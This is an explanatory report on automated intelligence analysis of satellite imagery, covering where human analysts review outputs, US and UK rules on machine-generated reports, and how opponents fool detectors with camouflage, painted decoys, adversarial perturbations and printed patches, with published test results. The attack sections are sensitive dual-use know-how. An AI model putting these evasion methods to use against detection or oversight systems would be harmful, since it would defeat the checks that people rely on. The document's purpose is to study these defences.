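# Human Analysts as a Defence Against Adversarial Manipulation of Automated Intelligence Analysis

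## What is automated intelligence analysis, and where do people sit in it?

Automated intelligence analysis is the use of software to help turn collected data, such as satellite images, intercepted signals and foreign news, into assessments for national security decision-makers. Most of this software now uses machine learning, in which programs called models learn patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Agencies use models because they collect more data than their staff can examine. An opponent who knows that a model will process an image before any person sees it can arrange the scene to mislead the model. A common defence is to keep trained analysts in the process. How much protection they give depends partly on which steps are automated and at which steps a person looks at the data or the results.

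Textbooks usually describe intelligence work as a cycle. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis on attacks against automated analysis, describes the common five-stage version: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. Processing is largely technical and includes decryption and translation. In analysis, someone weighs material that is often fragmentary or contradictory and decides what it means. Critics of the cycle point out that the stages overlap in practice, since an analyst who finds a gap will ask for more collection halfway through. A more useful term for automated work is "pipeline", the chain of steps that turns collected data into an intelligence product. That product is often finished intelligence, which is an assessment written for a decision-maker, as distinct from raw or partly processed reporting.

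### One airfield, from satellite to reader

When satellites regularly photograph a military airfield, analysts look mainly for changes in its routine. One expert interviewed for SPIE's *Satellite warriors* gave "Did we see more fighter planes on the airfield?" as a typical question, and explained that analysts learn a site's normal pattern of life so they can spot departures from it.

Collection comes first. A person or a machine has to decide which satellite photographs the airfield and when. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates American spy satellites. Its director, Scolese (2026), reports in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* that the office added more than 200 satellites in two years, and expects the fleet to outgrow what human operators can manage. The office is therefore applying models to mission planning and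 to recognition on board the spacecraft, and is experimenting with an interface that turns a plain-language request into instructions for the system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses the imagery, plans to keep a person at this step. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a service that will continuously present options to human collection managers.

The images then go through triage, which decides which items get further attention and which are set aside. A model might compare today's picture of the airfield with earlier ones and raise an alert if something has changed. NGA uses automated tip-offs and alerts of this kind. Its computer-vision programme Maven, which began as a Pentagon project in 2017, directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Such alerts are attractive because they can save analysts time. Lopez's *Artificial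 Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* reports that, according to Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, analysts might previously spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in familiar places. The drawback is that no one may ever see an image that triage sets aside.

Object detection finds the individual aircraft. To build a detector, people label objects in many images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Running the trained model on a new image, called "inference", produces detections. Each typically has a box around the object, a class such as "MiG-31", and a score for how strongly the model matches the object to that class. NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, outlined this sequence of labels, model, inference and detections in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes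 Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. The detector drops candidates that score below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The NRO gives analysts detection across hundreds of object classes. Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that NGA receives millions of detections a day and uses AI to sift those too. So triage can happen twice, first on the images and then on the detections.

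An aircraft count becomes more informative when combined with other sources, such as intercepted radio traffic or social media posts about fuel trucks on the road to the base. Software has done some of this combining for a long time. Scolese's example is the Red Dot programme, which in the years after 2001 combined signals with satellite imagery to estimate where insurgents had planted roadside bombs and warn troops nearby. For text, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models to summarise open-source material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. Combining sources also makes the results harder to check. Scolese conceded that fused results are not always immediately verifiable and often rest on measurements obscured deliberately or by nature.

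Drafting turns the count into a statement about what it means, and the count alone can mislead. Satellite photographs of a Soviet facility showed fewer Tu-22M "Backfire" bombers in 1982 than earlier, but according to The Space Review, this was probably because the programme was growing: the bomber had entered full-scale production and needed fewer test flights. A perfect detector would have produced the lower count without explaining it. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) identifies the core of analysts' work as the part such a detector leaves undone: forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent.

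Models have begun to do some of this work. Language models summarise large volumes of data for NRO customers, and NGA has started to train commercial models on its own past reporting. Defense One (2025) reported that Whitworth also wants models for warning that in some sense reason about the equipment and behaviour they detect.

Dissemination delivers the product to its users. An analyst may have time to trace the sources and investigate anomalies, but a soldier gets fused information in near real time and has to act on it. Some products now reach dissemination without an analyst. According to UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026), the CIA disclosed in April 2026 that a machine had written an entire intelligence report.

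### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

The usual terms for the human role come from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divided robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so by itself, under an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without human input. The military already used these phrases, and the report cited a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly move from "in" the loop to "on" it. As Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review, the Pentagon's 2012 directive used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for what the campaigners called "on the loop". The directive counted these supervised systems as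 a kind of autonomous weapon.

Carried over to intelligence, the terms describe what happens to an output:

- Human in the loop: an output goes no further until a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.
- Full automation: no person checks an output before it reaches its reader.

The weapons debate also produced a warning about relying on these labels. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a supervisor present, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Its report classed C-RAM, a simpler American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic and not fully autonomous, but noted that commentators already questioned how effective its human supervision was. The operator was nominally on the loop, but the military analyst Peter W. Singer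 observed that the operator had half a second to override the machine and that few were willing to do so.

The errors a human check can catch differ between strikes and intelligence judgements. Human Rights Watch worried chiefly about weapons that fire at people they should not, and a person who must approve every shot can prevent that error. Intelligence can fail just as badly by leaving something out. If the pipeline misses a squadron of bombers, it produces no output about them, so the person approving outputs has nothing about them to review.

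Nearly every intelligence product has a human reader, but that reader is usually unable to check it. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers of "their senses and sense-making", and gives the example of a military planner who cannot observe an enemy's missiles firsthand. Similarly, a minister who reads that twelve fighters have arrived at an airfield cannot see the airfield to check. The definition of full automation therefore depends on checks made before the product reaches its reader.

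An assessment can often wait an hour, and analysts can withdraw or correct it, unlike a fired shell. But a bad strike tends to become visible quickly, while analysts can test an assessment's accuracy only in retrospect, as Lievisse Adriaanse notes. By then, other products may have repeated it. The difference from weapons is also smaller where detections feed straight into targeting. Whitworth told the same 2025 audience that Army leaders wanted units using Maven to make a thousand decisions an hour on choosing or dismissing targets, which is one every 3.6 seconds for a whole unit.

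### Different degrees of automation at different steps

In engineering psychology, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single label for a whole pipeline hides these differences. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is known as human in the loop. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the action, which is one form of human on the loop.

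The table applies the four functions to the airfield. The arrangement is an illustration, and agencies could divide the work differently.

| Step | Function | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Acquiring information | Proposes satellite passes | Chooses among them |
| Triage | Acquiring information | Sets aside images without apparent change | Nothing |
| Object detection | Analysing information | Marks and counts aircraft | Looks at low-scoring detections |
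| Combination | Analysing information | Links the count to signals and text | Examines surprising links |
| Drafting | Selecting a decision | Summarises the evidence | Writes the judgement |
| Dissemination | Implementing an action | Delivers the text | Approves its release |

An official could truthfully say that this pipeline has a human in the loop, because nothing leaves it without an analyst's approval. But no human checks the triage. The analyst who signs the final text knows about the airfield only from the images that triage passed on, and mostly from the detector's counts of what they show. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which step the human checks.

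Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes the human work that remains, as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who once searched an image for aircraft now reviews boxes that a model has drawn on it, and someone good at searching may be less good at judging boxes.

### Deceiving the machine

An adversarial input is data that an opponent has made or altered so that a model misreads it. It is a form of what militaries have long called denial and deception. Denial keeps an opponent from learning the truth, for instance by putting aircraft under netting. Deception gives the opponent something false to believe, such as a field of dummy tanks. Traditional camouflage had to fool a human observer, but a model may rely on quite different features of an image, so an adversarial input can fool it while looking absurd to a person. Adversarial inputs can also take forms that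 have no equivalent in physical camouflage and decoys, such as corrupted training data and instructions hidden in a document.

American intelligence officials were treating this as a practical problem by 2018. On 11 and 12 December 2018, the US National Academies held a workshop in Berkeley, California, on how to assess machine-generated intelligence products and respond to "adversarial manipulation of analytical inputs". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded the workshop, which followed up concerns about quality from the office's own 2017 workshop. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) reports that David Isaacson of that office said false material was increasing while the volume of digital information already exceeded what the agencies' staff could vet.

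Another speaker, Anthony Hoogs of the software company Kitware, said that automated methods can fail even without an opponent. Commercial training data such as internet video looks different from military surveillance video, so methods that work on one often fail on the other, according to the National Academies proceedings. Hoogs resisted the conclusion that successful attacks prove machine learning is brittle, but he wanted more research on assurance and on where data comes from.

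Manipulation can make a system miss something real (concealment) or report something false (fabrication). There have been examples of both at Russian airfields since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The concealment case is a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base, which a satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows with car tyres laid over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Schuyler Moore, a senior technologist at US Central Command, confirmed in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers that compare targets with stored images. The Barents Observer's *Olenya airbase covers up amid drone fears* quotes Moore as saying that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". A person looking at the photograph can easily see that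 it shows a large bomber with tyres on it.

Satellite images of Belbek airfield in occupied Crimea, published on 26 October 2023, showed four real MiG-31 interceptors and four fabricated ones, painted as silhouettes on the tarmac. The open-source analyst MT Anderson told them apart because the painted ones cast no shadows, according to Meduza's *Satellite images of Russian airfield in annexed Crimea show fighter jets painted* (2023). A detector that accepted the silhouettes would have counted eight MiG-31s instead of four. Sometimes the surroundings make a decoy even easier to spot. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) included a British defence ministry image of an attack helicopter parked on top of a painted Su-30.

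Both measures were probably aimed at weapons rather than at intelligence pipelines. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), thought the painted jets were likely meant to divert attack drones with simple image recognition. The principle also applies to intelligence models, which, like a weapon's seeker, have to recognise an aircraft from its appearance. The tricks did not always work. Africk reported in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* that several of the bases Ukraine struck with drones in June 2025 had simple decoys and tyre-covered planes, and that neither misled the attackers.

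An analyst reviewing a model's output can catch a fabricated aircraft much more easily than a concealed one. The model marks the fabricated aircraft with a box, so the analyst can open the image and notice the missing shadow. Because a concealed aircraft has no box, the analyst must go back to the original image unprompted to find it, and in a pipeline like the one in the table, triage may already have set that image aside. An opponent could also combine the two methods. If it hid four interceptors and painted four fake ones, the airfield's count would be the same as the day before, and a triage model that looks for changes in the count would raise no alert.

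## How much analysis is left to machines, and what is the case for it?

American agencies have automated much of the work of finding objects and events in collected data, and at least two have also let machines produce whole reports. The share of their output that reaches readers unchecked is not public. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials' speeches, and some headlines overstated what the officials said.

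### What the agencies have disclosed

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of NGA, announced that the agency had begun labelling intelligence made by machines with the standard phrase "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know that what they were looking at "has not been touched by human hands", so that they could ask questions and understand the risk. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to routinely label its products this way.

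The label also includes a grid that records which steps a machine performed, with entries for exploitation (extracting information from the image) and dissemination. Some labelled products may therefore contain human work, because an analyst could have studied the image before a machine sent out the result. But Whitworth also spoke of products that were "100 percent machine-generated", so at least some apparently had no person at either step. NGA did not release the template.

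The CIA's machine-written report is a less clear case of full automation. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, disclosed it on 9 April 2026 and described it as the agency's first. The CIA produced the report in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described the report as written with no human involvement, but an analyst may still have read it before it went out.

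Ellis's plans for ordinary analysts are more modest, at least at first. Within two years, the CIA wants AI "coworkers" in all of its analytic platforms to flag trends, edit drafts and check them against the agency's standards for analysis. Ellis promised that a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but also said that it would help draft key judgements. Those are the main conclusions of an assessment, so a model that proposes them is doing some of the thinking even if an analyst rewrites every line. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, within a decade.

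The bluntest statement came from Major General Chris Povak, deputy director of the NRO, the satellite agency, at a forum on 3 December 2025. With far more data, more spacecraft and more customers, he said, the time for "people in the loop, on the loop, doing manual processes" had gone. *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*, a longer account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, shows that he was discussing the ground systems that operate the satellites. The NRO had automated parts of satellite command, fault response and the scheduling of satellites for particular tasks. This context considerably changes the meaning of the headline on Mesch (2025), *NRO deputy*, which said that the days of humans in the loop "are over".

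So the remark was about running a fleet, and it is weak evidence that the NRO wants to abolish analysts' judgement. It still matters for deception, because the scheduling software helps decide which airfields the satellites photograph, and analysts can't review pictures that were never taken. The NRO is also testing autonomy on the satellites themselves. In Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025), Scolese described research satellites called Big Impact that test operations "where they can make decisions".

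Some of the NRO's plans come close to analysis. Scolese told the 2026 GEOINT Symposium that the office was introducing a framework of AI agents to work across its systems. One aim is to automatically combine several streams of reporting, characterise the activity they describe, and alert users to whatever seems important. Another is for agents to watch for gaps in what is known and direct satellites to fill them. "Characterising" activity at an airfield could mean anything from counting aircraft to deciding that a squadron is preparing to attack.

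### Data volume

The arguments for removing analysts apply to two kinds of work. One is finding information and passing it on, such as spotting a missile launcher in an image and sending its position to a pilot. The other is judging what information means, such as deciding whether the launcher is there for an exercise or a war. Officials often say "AI" helps with both, but an argument for removing analysts can be strong for finding information and weak for judging what it means.

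Officials most often justify machine analysis by the volume of data. According to Defense Daily, Povak forecast in 2023 that within a decade the NRO would have four times as many satellites, which would deliver more than ten times as many signals and images. By December 2025 the office's new constellation of small satellites had made more than 160,000 collections. Whitworth said that NGA holds more data than any other intelligence agency and that people need the humility to accept help with it.

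If an analyst needed ten seconds to check each of NGA's detections, checking one million of them, less than one day's output, would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour shifts. If the volume grew tenfold and the staff stayed the same size, analysts could check only a tenth of the share they check now. Without machines, realistically nobody would look at most images at all, so volume is a very good argument for automating triage and detection.

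The growth in data is a weaker argument for automating judgement, because a president does not read ten times as many assessments when satellites take ten times as many photographs. Supporters of automation could answer that the number of readers is growing too, as Povak said of the NRO's customers, and that each wants something different. That would justify machine-written answers to many small factual questions. It would do little to justify leaving an assessment of an enemy's intentions to a machine, since an agency writes relatively few of those and can assign an analyst to each.

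The volume argument for automation is strongest at triage, which is also the step where an opponent gains most from concealment. Having analysts check a sample of the discarded images would remove only part of the risk of missing what an opponent has hidden.

### Speed

The National Reconnaissance Office's *Dr. Scolese speaks at AAS Goddard Space Science Symposium* (2026) quotes Scolese: "Everybody wants information faster". Povak said that the new constellation had cut the time from collection to distribution from hours to less than ten minutes, and that it should fall to seconds in the coming years. If the process took five seconds, an analyst would no longer have time for a one-minute check.

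Supporters of automation can now cite Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. These figures appear in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force. Software called the Maven Smart System, which incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude, combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

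The cockpit warnings are the best case for doing without a human check. A missile battery can move or fire within 20 minutes, and a pilot who turns away from a false threat usually loses less than one who flies into a real threat. But a check might have preserved most of the gain in speed. An analyst who took 30 seconds over each warning would still have delivered it 40 to 60 times faster than before, if the rest of the process took almost no time. Whether a check justifies that delay depends on how often the warnings are wrong and how quickly the threat moves. An opponent who learns that crews react to unchecked warnings also has a reason to fabricate some.

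The number of targets struck is harder to interpret. It measures pace but does not show how many targets were correctly chosen, or how many planners had selected before the war began. Choosing a target also involves judging what a building is for and who is likely to be inside. In Brennan's view, the speed of the campaign makes it more important that analysts know when to question a machine's recommendation.

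A more ambitious version of the speed argument concerns an opponent who removes people from decisions first. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that software can cut the time needed to observe and interpret events almost to nothing, but a decision still takes as long as the person making it needs. An enemy that lets machines decide will act many times faster. The article's best evidence comes from computer security, where an industry tracker it cites found that the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits a day for someone to approve a repair may be too late.

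The same article lists intelligence analysis among the areas where people "add real value", and confines its case to contests in which speed decides the outcome. Warning of a missile attack is one such contest. Assessing whether a country is expanding its bomber fleet is not, because the answer will be much the same tomorrow and a mistaken one could influence purchases and plans for years.

The article also raises an awkward question about what a reviewer does. Redoing the machine's work wastes most of the time the machine saved, but a check that doesn't redo it adds delay and perhaps little safety. This objection is serious when the machine has combined hundreds of sources, because nobody can retrace its steps in a minute. It is less serious when checking is much easier than searching. Finding the aircraft in thousands of airfield images takes a long time, but an analyst may need only a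 few seconds to reject a painted decoy that a detector has marked.

### Staffing and consistency

The usual figure for staff savings comes from the US Army. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 during the Iraq war. The Maven Smart System, which is mainly for sharing and combining military data, is separate from the imagery programme that NGA runs under the Maven name.

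The comparison may be only roughly fair, since the two operations took place some twenty years apart with different weapons and communications, but a hundredfold reduction in staff would still be remarkable. The figure supports using fewer people to find, sort and pass on targets, but it provides little evidence about whether the remaining 20 could also be removed.

It does suggest how little attention they might be able to give each decision. At the thousand targeting decisions an hour that Army leaders want, 2,000 people could spend two hours of staff time on each one. Twenty people could spend 72 seconds, even if they did nothing else, so an army that made the full cut in staff would also lose most of its capacity to check the decisions.

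The NRO cites staffing as a reason to automate its satellite fleet, but Scolese said that replacing people with machines "doesn't add value to our mission". He wants automation to take over tedious tasks so that people have more time for creative and intellectual work, where he thinks they still greatly outperform AI. Models are improving quickly, so that advantage may not last. If it doesn't, the staffing argument will start to apply to judgement as well.

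Officials say less about consistency in their speeches. A detector applies the same cut-off to every image, while analysts get tired and disagree with one another. Ellis's plan for software that compares drafts with a written standard relies on the same argument. Consistency is valuable in counting, where a change in the total should reflect a change at the airfield and not a change of analysts. It is less obviously valuable in judgement, where disagreement between analysts can reveal that the evidence is weak. It can also help an opponent, because a painted aircraft that fools a detector once will probably fool every copy of that detector, whereas several analysts would have to make the same mistake separately. Supporters of automation reply that people are easy to deceive too, and that a reviewer may accept the machine's answer without questioning it.

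Together, the arguments support extensive automation of finding and delivery, but they are much weaker for judgement, except where a warning loses its value within seconds. The Cipher Brief makes a similar distinction in a separate article on intelligence reform, arguing that imagery, intercepted signals and open sources suit AI because they are rich in data and easy to measure, while rigorous analysis is harder to speed up. Finding still involves some judgement, because setting an image aside during automated triage is in effect a judgement that nothing in it matters.

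### Officials' own reservations

Whitworth, who announced the "no human hands" label, named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". In all three, a wrong output can kill someone quickly. But the argument for using machines because they are faster is also strongest in targeting and warning, so waiting for a human check would do the most harm in two of the three areas where officials most want one.

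Scolese's main worry was explainability, the ability to trace how a model reached its result. "We must understand how we got to the product", he said in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office*. He said software that schedules satellites is relatively easy to check, because engineers can run tests and see whether the schedule works, but software that analyses and combines sensor data is much harder, partly because it often works in real time.

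Deception makes this worse. Engineers can test a detector on old images whose contents are already known. But when a new image shows a hostile airfield, the agency doesn't yet know the true number of aircraft, and the opponent may have tampered with the evidence. An explanation of the model's result would help an analyst who had time to read it. For example, if it showed that the detector had relied only on the outline of a wing, the analyst would know to look for paint. When a product goes straight to its reader, no analyst has the chance to make that check first.

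*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects and analyses foreign signals, expects AI to make work that takes days or weeks go "much faster". But the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that model output will "always require that human to double-, triple-check", ExecutiveGov reported.

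Kosiba's promise was about compliance with the law. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise describes NSA staff as giving final approval that AI systems follow laws and regulations. Kosiba also said that a model cannot replace an analyst's creative thinking. But a lawyer or compliance officer can correctly approve a report that relies on a forged message, since the agency may have intercepted the forgery legally. A promise of human review therefore offers little protection against deception unless the reviewers are looking for it.

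### What the rules allow

The main American standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, does not require a human author. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in 2015. It requires products to be objective, timely, politically independent and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and judgements, and considering alternative explanations. These requirements apply to the finished text, and a machine could in principle meet them.

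One of the directive's standards covers how a product describes the quality of its sources, and it lists possible denial and deception among the factors the product can address. A report of eight interceptors at Belbek that never raised the possibility of decoys would be poor work by that standard, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a language model can easily add a sentence about possible deception even if no check was made. The CIA's planned coworkers may have a similar weakness when they compare drafts with tradecraft standards, because a perfectly worded draft can still rest on false evidence.

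For a time, a second document dealt with machine-written reports explicitly. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which the Biden administration issued that October, had two relevant provisions:

- It prohibited agencies from producing and disseminating reports based solely on AI outputs unless a sufficient warning let readers recognise this.
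- It presumed that the use of AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence was "high impact", which brought further safeguards.

The framework therefore allowed full automation, provided that readers knew about it. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, as far as practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators, guard against overreliance on the system, and ensure "appropriate" human consideration or oversight. None of this clearly required a person to approve each report. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations.

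NGA's label closely fits the first provision, although Whitworth presented it as the agency's own innovation. The label offers limited protection against manipulation. A commander who sees it may treat a count of aircraft with more caution or ask NGA to have someone look at the image, but the label cannot help the commander notice an aircraft that the system missed. The rule also left a large gap because it covered only reports based *solely* on AI outputs. If a model discarded the crucial image and an analyst then wrote an honest report from the rest, the rule required no warning.

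The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum did not name the framework, but Biden's had ordered it as guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It did not criticise the rule on warnings, which seems to have lapsed with the rest of the framework. NGA can keep its label, but no public presidential rule now appears to require it.

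The Trump memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition, so the definition does not require anyone to approve an output before release. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI and a strategy for managing its risks. These could protect against deception better than a warning label did, if the tests include deliberate attempts to fool the systems.

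Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to set out the details in a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. No public text seems to have appeared, but a classified annex was due by the same date, so stricter rules may exist in secret. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little idea how to protect rights in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* includes a more sympathetic view of the policy as a way to manage risk while using the technology.

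Britain has no obvious counterpart to the American rule on warnings. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British agencies are probably using AI for tasks such as summarising, translating and picking out key information. The campaign group had to infer much of this from limited public information and from practice abroad. It found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance law, has serious gaps in its coverage of AI.

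The group wants clear prohibitions on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. British data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about individuals by the intelligence services, with exemptions for national security. Such rules protect people whom a machine might wrongly label as suspects, but they would not require anyone to check a machine's report on a foreign airfield, which contains no personal data and involves no decision about an individual.

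## How can an adversary fool models that read images and signals?

An opponent has to push a real aircraft's score below the detector's cut-off to hide it, or push a score above the cut-off to make the detector report an aircraft that isn't there. Both attacks change the input to a trained model, whereas poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from.

### Why a small change can alter the answer

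A model receives an image as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 800 by 800 pixels contains 1.92 million numbers, three for each pixel. A very simple detector might multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and report an aircraft if the total is high enough. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every number by 0.01 is hard to notice, but the total falls by about 19 if every change is in the direction that lowers it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.01.

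Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes they often behave roughly like one. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find the right direction with the same calculus that trained it. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The standard formula is:

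$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The attacker looks for the change that makes the model most wrong, among all changes no larger than $\varepsilon$. The value of $p$ specifies how to measure a change's size. Under one common choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

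The bound keeps the altered image close to the original, but an opponent doesn't have to stay within it. Someone hiding a bomber from a model, for example, may not mind if the bomber looks strange. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) credits earlier researchers with pointing out that real threats can go well beyond the bound.

### From altered pixels to altered objects

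The formula assumes that the attacker can edit the image itself. To edit an agency's own images, an attacker would usually have to break into its network. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, argued that an intruder could do far more damage there than altering pixels would. They thought tampering was more realistic when one service collects the images and another processes them, since someone could alter the images on the way. An agency that buys commercial satellite images has a somewhat similar arrangement.

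Opponents can more easily alter the scene. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker prints and places on or near an object. The attacker can change the colours within the patch by any amount but leaves everything outside it unchanged, so the limit is on the patch's area rather than on the change to each pixel. The patch also has to work under unknown viewing conditions, so Hartnett and colleagues randomly rotated, resized, moved and brightened it during design, searching for a pattern that raised the model's loss across all these variations.

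Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out several practical limits in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, a vehicle has only so much flat surface, and a distant camera blurs fine detail. At the resolution they used, 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be fewer than seven pixels wide, and most of its pattern would disappear. A bomber with a 50-metre wingspan would still be more than 160 pixels across, so large shapes on large aircraft should survive much better than small decals on trucks.

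Camouflage applies the same idea to a whole surface. A decoy gives the model the features of an object that isn't there, and a false signal does the same to a radar or a radio receiver.

### Recent tests on overhead images

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the airfield example. Four plain-coloured squares were digitally added to each of 407 aircraft in 100 overhead images. A search program tried different positions and colours for the squares and kept changes that lowered the detector's confidence. It used only the detector's output, with no knowledge of its internals. The table shows the share of aircraft that three widely used detectors missed.

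| Detector | Unaltered images | Random noise | Optimised squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3u | 4.7% | 7.1% | 78.9% |
| YOLOv5u | 1.5% | 3.0% | 79.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% | 11.3% | 88.2% |

The squares cut YOLOv5u's detection rate from 98.5% to 20.4%. But Guo and colleagues used a program to tune the squares to each image and then tested them on that same image, whereas a real opponent has to paint an aircraft before the satellite photographs it. They also stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all four. They did not vary the camera's position, the angle, the light or the resolution in that test, so it is unclear whether the squares would still work on a satellite's next pass.

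Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this kind of tuning matters. They attacked SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background instead of drawing boxes. When they tuned a printable patch to each image, it worked in all 24 test cases. A single printable patch used for every vehicle, altitude and position worked in only 10. Guo and colleagues' figures may therefore be closer to an upper limit than to what an opponent could expect in the field.

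In the main experiment, Shrestha and colleagues placed decals on simulated vehicles that a drone photographed from 19 to 63 metres up. Against SegFormer-B0, the decals' success rate fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it pointed more than 60 degrees away from vertical. Height had a larger effect, with the success rate in near-vertical views falling from 69% below 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres. Light made less difference, with success rates between 11% and 17% from morning to evening.

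Object detectors were much harder to fool than segmentation models. The optimised decal made four detectors miss vehicles at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control decal of the same size did. The researchers also put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs at equivalent heights within the simulated range, but the decal did not work in any of them. With so few trials, its true success rate could still have been as high as 13%, so the physical test could not show whether the simulation's prediction of 12% was too optimistic.

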